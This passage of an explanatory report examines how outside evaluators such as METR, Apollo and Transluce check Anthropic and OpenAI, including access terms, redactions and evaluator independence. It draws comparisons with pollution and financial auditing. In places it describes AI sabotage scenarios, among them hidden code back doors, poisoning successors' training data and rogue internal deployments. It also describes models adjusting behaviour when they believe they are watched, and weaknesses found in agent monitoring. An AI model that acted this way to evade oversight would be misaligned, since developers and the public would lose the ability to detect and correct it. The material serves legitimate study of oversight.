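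The second check is an external review of the Risk Report. Anthropic calls the process an experiment and says it will work towards making such reviews normal practice, but it is required to commission one only if two conditions are both met. First, the report must cover a "highly capable" model, which is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Second, the public version must be "significantly redacted", which means it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers unable to meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions.

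Anthropic decides whether the first condition holds. The second depends on "the judgment of" the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the wording suggests that it holds if any one of them thinks so. The Trust can also request a public or private review when neither condition holds, but no outside reviewer can require one.

The first condition became harder to apply in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents Anthropic issued a day apart. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November, the company said it had met the research threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner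 points out that both can be true. But the policy applies the term "highly capable" to individual models. On a strict reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having a highly capable model, and its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, would then need no external review. On a looser reading, the first condition now holds. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes such judgement calls.

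A summary table in the same policy seems to contain a broader commitment. For a company past the research threshold, it lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one credible and disinterested party, with no condition about redactions. But according to a footnote, the table is only an overview and adds no separate plans, so the narrower rule probably applies.

Outsiders may also disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, only the company's own conclusion about the research threshold triggers a required review.

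When a review is required, the reviewers need significant experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities, including knowledge of how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, which excludes teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not have a family member, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice.

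The reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do. If there are several reviewers, they may divide it up, as long as at least one sees each section. Anthropic can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to spend some time answering questions. It asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and made their decision, and the policy doesn't require them to wait for the reviewers or change course afterwards. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board's, and may later require this.

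The reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how to reduce the risks further. They also judge the redactions, including whether the public version leaves out anything material to their disagreements. They must not disclose confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

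These terms let reviewers speak fairly freely but give them little evidence to examine. Reviewers can find a weak inference in the report or an important fact that Anthropic removed from the public version. But the policy gives them no right to inspect the systems the report describes, so they would have difficulty detecting an error that Anthropic's own staff believed.

METR's reviews of the August report had different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. For the research section, METR also saw extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR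 disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Looking for the missing classifiers

The last column applies each method to the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers on its contractor platforms, to give a rough idea of what the method can establish. The entries are judgements, since nobody tried any of the methods on the gap while it was open.

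| Method | Adherence | Adequacy | Would it have found the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Strong, if the reviewer sees records and systems | Outside its scope | Only with technical access and a control that covered every platform |
| Audit at AAL-1 | Partial, and dependent on what the company provides | Partial, and mostly about one system | Probably not |
| Audit at AAL-2 | Stronger, and across the company | Compares practices with the best in the industry | Possibly, because of the wider scope |
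| Claim-by-claim assessment | Limited to claims about conduct | Strong for the claims on the list | Yes, if the list included the claim that classifiers covered all traffic and the assessor could test it |
| Embedded evaluation | Strong within the areas it covers | Strong within the areas it covers | Not reliably, because the three recommended areas do not include contractor platforms |
| Anthropic's annual review | Main procedures only | Outside its scope | Almost certainly not |
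| Anthropic's external review | Limited to what the report reveals | Judges the report's reasoning | Only if a reviewer's question led someone at Anthropic to look |

Employee-like access alone would not have been enough. An embedded evaluator studying how Anthropic monitors its own agents could have spent months there without any reason to look at a contractor's screen. The most useful step would have been to list every route a person could use to reach a model, then test each route with a harmless request that the classifiers should block. This requires access to the systems but no new science of evaluation, and a compliance reviewer with the right control could do it as well as an expert on misalignment.

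## What have outside evaluators been able to confirm?

METR has done much of the outside checking of frontier developers so far. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of single sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. METR has tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low but has found fault with Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. METR's access grew over that period, but by November 2026 it could no longer make public most of the evidence it found most informative.

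### The pilot review of October 2025

The earliest review concerned Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic argued in a pilot report that these models posed a very low risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own against its developers' intentions and contributes to a later catastrophe. The company described nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding back doors in code or poisoning its successors' training data.

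METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the private material that Anthropic let METR read: the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind the company's conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It had Anthropic complete an "assurance checklist", which asked the company to confirm assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, but METR could not publish the answers. Those answers are still Anthropic's own statements, although lying to an evaluator who can interview staff and compare documents is riskier than lying in a press statement.

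METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. It fully accepted that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, and mostly accepted that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities, so its finding of low risk applies only to models of roughly that level.

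Anthropic had cut fairly little from the public version, mainly technical details about how it trains its models and how they differ between generations. It asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any cut affected a disagreement. METR found the balance reasonable. The only cuts that mattered to its assessment concerned how far Anthropic had scaled up training for Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a short description of that information to the final version.

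The review also led Anthropic to improve its report. An earlier version of the review contained six significant criticisms and 17 minor ones. The published version contains three significant and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic fixed problems in the meantime. But people who read only the final report cannot tell how good the company's reasoning was before an outsider corrected it.

### A sound conclusion with weak support

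METR avoided that problem in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI automating research. METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as Anthropic first supplied it and one that accounted for planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original.

Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research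 substantially before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR therefore confirmed in May that the risk was very low, but not that Anthropic had shown this in February. The quality of Anthropic's reasoning is a better guide to how far to trust its next report than whether this conclusion turned out to be right.

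The review does make METR's favourable verdicts more informative, because in this case METR came close to withholding one.

### Four companies in one exercise

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the report, frames the question as whether AIs can already start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, in which they run without the company's permission.

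METR tested the companies' internal models and could read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It also saw non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It grouped its six main findings under means, motive and opportunity. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites this work to argue that a company's procedures, controls and norms often matter as much to the risk as the model does. An outsider who receives only a finished model cannot examine any of those.

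METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public evidence about it METR could publish. METR states that no company held back anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text, so readers know where the gaps are. The arrangement was slow given that developers keep replacing their agents. METR's observations ended on 16 March, and the report appeared in May.

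### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next large project was an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The assessment is directly relevant to the threshold in Anthropic's policy that applies when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list, which includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and forecasts for a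 future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

METR's access was limited. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It took the models' benchmark scores from Anthropic. In the spring, by contrast, METR had tested internal models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

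The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic adapted it from a design by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Someone with only this evidence could reasonably believe that research had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR settled on "about twice" partly from evidence it could not publish.

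Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

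The policy's threshold is a doubling, so the public sentence, though not false, made Anthropic seem further from the threshold than its private analysis justified. No outsider could have discovered this from the public version.

### What readers can check and what they have to trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. Under its October 2026 disclosure policy, METR could tell readers when its findings depended on redacted information. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that had most informed them.

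METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It withheld key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below also shows whom readers have to trust for each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What METR could publish | Whose word readers have to take |
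|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results for released models | The trend, and how it changes under other assumptions | Nobody's for the most part, because others can test the same models |
| Benchmark results for unreleased models | Their effect on the trend | Anthropic's, because METR did not run the models |
| The views of Anthropic's staff | Some remarks and the averages of informal polls | The staff's, and METR's for choosing fairly |
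| Key intermediate measures | That they exist and informed the conclusions | METR's |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | That they exist and informed the conclusions | METR's |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | That METR examined them | METR's |
| The split of computing power between capabilities and safety | That Anthropic dropped a planned check | Anthropic's |

METR could not always publish the evidence it valued. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold on average. METR considered this very loose evidence, and a speedup in individuals' work is different from a speedup in the whole company's progress. METR's readers can see this figure but not the intermediate measures.

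The results for unreleased models did help the public. They make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the released models alone. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Mowshowitz also thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence, as well as its accuracy in reporting it.

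That judgement matters because the result is so close to Anthropic's threshold. Suppose AI caused 80 percent of the increase in the pace of progress. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling. If the pace rose to 2.5 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to 2.2 times, which is more than a doubling. Both cases are within the range that would not have surprised METR.

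Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In its companion review of the August Risk Report, METR says only that it was plausible Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement supports METR's general picture, but it does not confirm METR's estimate of the current pace because it was partly a forecast.

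Many people will see only a short news summary of the finding. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This omits that the finding covers only well-specified tasks, a limit METR had stressed because it does not know how far such gains carry over to other work.

### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, publicly defended the decision. According to Brinsa, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

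Both of those reasons may be sincere. A company has a good safety reason to keep such methods from its rivals if it fears a race, and a good commercial reason if it wants to win one. Since either reason would lead to the same redactions, outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which one prevailed.

METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, by Brinsa's account, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It had been more comfortable in October 2025, when it judged that Anthropic's small redactions struck a reasonable balance. This is partly because Anthropic can explain why a weak model is unlikely to commit sabotage without revealing much about its methods, whereas evidence about what speeds up research mostly concerns those methods.

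Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers do not compete with Anthropic, so showing them the evidence in confidence would largely address the company's stated concern, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. A second evaluator could also examine the same evidence on similar terms. The public still couldn't see the evidence, but would know whether two independent teams interpreted it the same way.

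Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was free to disclose this, so readers know that the question is open.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, while METR's team was working at Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted the evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks.

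Gyges rejects the comparison, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The abandoned check of computing power somewhat supports this point, since Anthropic could call it off.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee level" access for outside researchers. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, as Anthropic describes it, is less demanding than these pledges and calls for companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

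Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, describes how the company began to keep the pledge. It gave a METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports.

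Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. It is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR's November assessment only partly meets that standard, because nobody without the redacted data can repeat its central judgement.

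METR published that assessment three weeks after the October announcement, but the project had begun in August and the October terms did not apply to it. Anthropic kept its broader right to redact, whereas the October terms allow only narrow redactions. Readers can therefore learn little from the heavy redactions in November about how the new arrangement will work. METR's first report under that arrangement will be a better test.

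### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares their arrangements to METR's two arrangements at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's research assessment at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data, analyses and forecasts, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
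| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly everything open to the company's risk assessment staff | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, and restricts the use of conversations with staff |
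| METR at OpenAI | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
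| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can be reasonable when a report reveals a flaw that the company hasn't fixed yet, but it makes findings about quickly changing models less valuable. METR's assessment at Anthropic came out a week after the team finished.

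Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

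Apollo plans to publish two reports, in which it can explain what it could not assess. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Under another rule, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that the team skipped a safety test. If Apollo cannot find records to prove this and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report. But hearing casual remarks is one of the main benefits of working inside a company, and the rule lets OpenAI keep them private unless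 Apollo can confirm them independently.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, and OpenAI had to approve each of them. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

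The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because models that had not yet been released carried out the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce finds something alarming in such a model, the board committee will read about it in the full report, but the public will not.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its pledge

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. He objects that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI says they fulfill its commitments under the White House accord, which he finds plausible, but the company did not mention Altman's pledge, so he suspects it is backing away from that stronger commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

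The evidence on the level of access favours Mowshowitz. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

OpenAI's best defence is that this is only a first phase. It and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz himself hopes the pilot will lead to what Altman promised. Starting small is sensible when a company has to protect model weights and trade secrets from people it has not worked with in this way before. But Altman did not describe employee-level access as a distant goal, and Anthropic gave METR something close to it about a month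 after making its own pledge.

An earlier exercise shows why continuing access matters for checking fixes. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.

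The new agreements may produce good evidence about OpenAI's models and about the tests and monitors meant to catch misbehaviour. But as OpenAI describes the agreements, none of the four gives an evaluator the job of checking whether the company keeps its framework commitments, a task Amodei had put first when describing the evaluator's role.

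## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

Frontier developers choose their own evaluators and can usually end the arrangement when they like. The best experimental evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

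### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to send the state regulator an audit every year. Under the old arrangement, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

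The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement:

- The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
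- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Back-checks that auditors did not expect at some of the other plants showed how bad the old arrangement was. Auditors reported that 7 percent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73 percent of the plants, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

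The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. Plants under the new arrangement then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly at the dirtiest sites. Those sites had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

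The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the measurements. The old rules on certification and rotation had clearly not been enough alone.

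### What carries over to AI

A checker that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, whether it measures pollution or tests an AI model.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later and compare the two numbers. Some checks on AI developers can be repeated in a similar way, such as sending a harmless test request to see whether a classifier blocks it, or rerunning a capability test. But a judgement that a model is unlikely to undermine human control can't be checked by measuring again. Another team could offer its own opinion, but if the two disagreed, nobody would know which was wrong, so nobody could pay evaluators for accuracy as the researchers did in Gujarat.

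Writing in a personal capacity rather than for METR, Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying and auditing is "putting the cart before the horse". Cotra points out that developers rarely make standardised claims that a checker could cleanly confirm or refute.

Gujarat's back-checks also worked partly because auditors filed so many readings. If each report had an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor who falsified ten would have about an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. For an AI evaluator that published two misleading assessments, the chance would be only 36 percent. Because AI evaluators publish so few reports, someone would have to recheck most of them to deter leniency.

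Plants also knew the audit dates in advance, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. AI models may do something similar without anyone arranging it. Krywko's September article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* described an experiment by Transluce in which models adapted their behaviour to the person they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the person worked at an AI company.

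### Financial auditors and Nvidia

In financial auditing, companies still pay their own auditors, but the law adds safeguards. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of US public companies under a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. The act and later rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

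Restricting the other services a checker can sell to a client does not stop it from wanting to keep that client. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it supports the same conclusion.

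A recent failure at the chipmaker Nvidia seems to have had a different cause. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an outside auditor attests to management's assessment of the company's financial controls. Nvidia's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), had done so, according to the company's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to 25 January. But on 4 December, Nvidia told the SEC that investors could no longer rely on management's conclusions about those controls or on PwC's report on them, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026).

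Nvidia acknowledged "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting" and explained that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" (Bomey, 2026). Senior managers had not reported relationships as company policy required. Nvidia had also failed to give the right people the results of earlier internal reports about a former executive.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that PwC was lenient to keep a client. It may not have known what senior managers left unreported. An AI evaluator would face the same difficulty if it reviewed a developer's channels for reporting safety concerns, because the channels could look sound on paper while senior staff ignored them. This limits what changing who pays could achieve, since an evaluator paid by a pooled fund is no more likely than PwC to learn about a report that nobody passed on.

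The financial rules helped bring the problem into the open. Nvidia had a legal deadline for its quarterly report, could not meet it and had to explain why. Its shares fell 7.8 percent that day. An analyst told MarketWatch that the weaknesses did not appear to have led to errors in the accounts. A voluntary evaluation of an AI model has no such deadline, so a verdict can go out of date without anyone having to withdraw it.

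### What evaluators ask for

Six days after Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in frontier developers, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter lists five conditions they thought would make such work credible. The table compares these conditions with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

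| Condition | What it requires | How current arrangements compare |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings | Accenture meets this only if it has no other significant business with Anthropic |
| Different viewpoints | Developers admit several organisations, which can say where they disagree with one another and with staff | OpenAI has four assessors, but they have mostly different tasks |
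| Transparency | Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions protect only specific interests, such as security and privacy | Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits, and funding they can expect to keep after an unflattering report | METR's funding does not come from developers, but its access does |
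| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see | METR comes close at Anthropic, while Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's |

The first condition lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. That prevents the developer from buying a particular verdict, but the evaluator may still hope for another contract. Unpaid work can also fail the condition. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. METR approved the final text, but an evaluator that has to agree on its wording with the developer does not have full editorial control.

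Three people from Transluce signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall short of the letter's conditions on transparency and access. Refusing would have left Transluce with less access and the public with no report, so accepting was reasonable. The deal also suggests that an evaluator has little bargaining power when the developer can say no.

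### How independent is METR?

Gyges made the most detailed criticism of METR's independence two days before the letter. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority, and argues that METR is too closely connected to the company and has too few staff to check it.

METR disclosed some of the connections itself. Gyges quotes its statement that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for required reviews cover partners, relatives and housemates, but not friends.

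METR's funding is more independent of AI companies than its social ties are. It relies mainly on donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Any evaluator has to run the models it tests, and it would make little sense for developers to charge for that. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them would raise METR's costs for much more than evaluations.

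Gyges also traces an indirect funding route from Anthropic's investors to METR. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR split off, and later funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof. As METR describes it, its rule on donations covers developers' employees but not their investors. However, METR lists many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, which should make it harder for any one donor to influence its findings.

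These facts establish possible conflicts of interest, but they do not show that METR has been lenient. It has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in public and came close to rejecting one of the company's conclusions. However, Duflo and colleagues could measure the bias of Gujarat's auditors only because someone else repeated the readings. Nobody has repeated METR's assessments of Anthropic with the same access, so METR's record cannot establish whether it has been lenient. Financial auditors have to avoid certain conflicts whether or not anyone can prove that their work suffered, and Gyges has good reason to ask for the same here. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap and would not require Anthropic's permission.

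Part of the criticism is really aimed at Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. METR has been more modest, describing its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. It said it had not meant to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR has since moved closer to that role, and its mission now includes helping to provide ways to verify how developers are reducing risk.

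Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for any embedded evaluator, because it works on the developer's systems with the developer's permission. METR does not need Anthropic's money, but it does need access, and losing that would hurt METR in much the same way that losing a client hurts a commercial auditor. Expelling METR after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But quietly declining to renew an agreement, or granting a little less access next time, would attract much less attention.

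### Friends, staff and salaries

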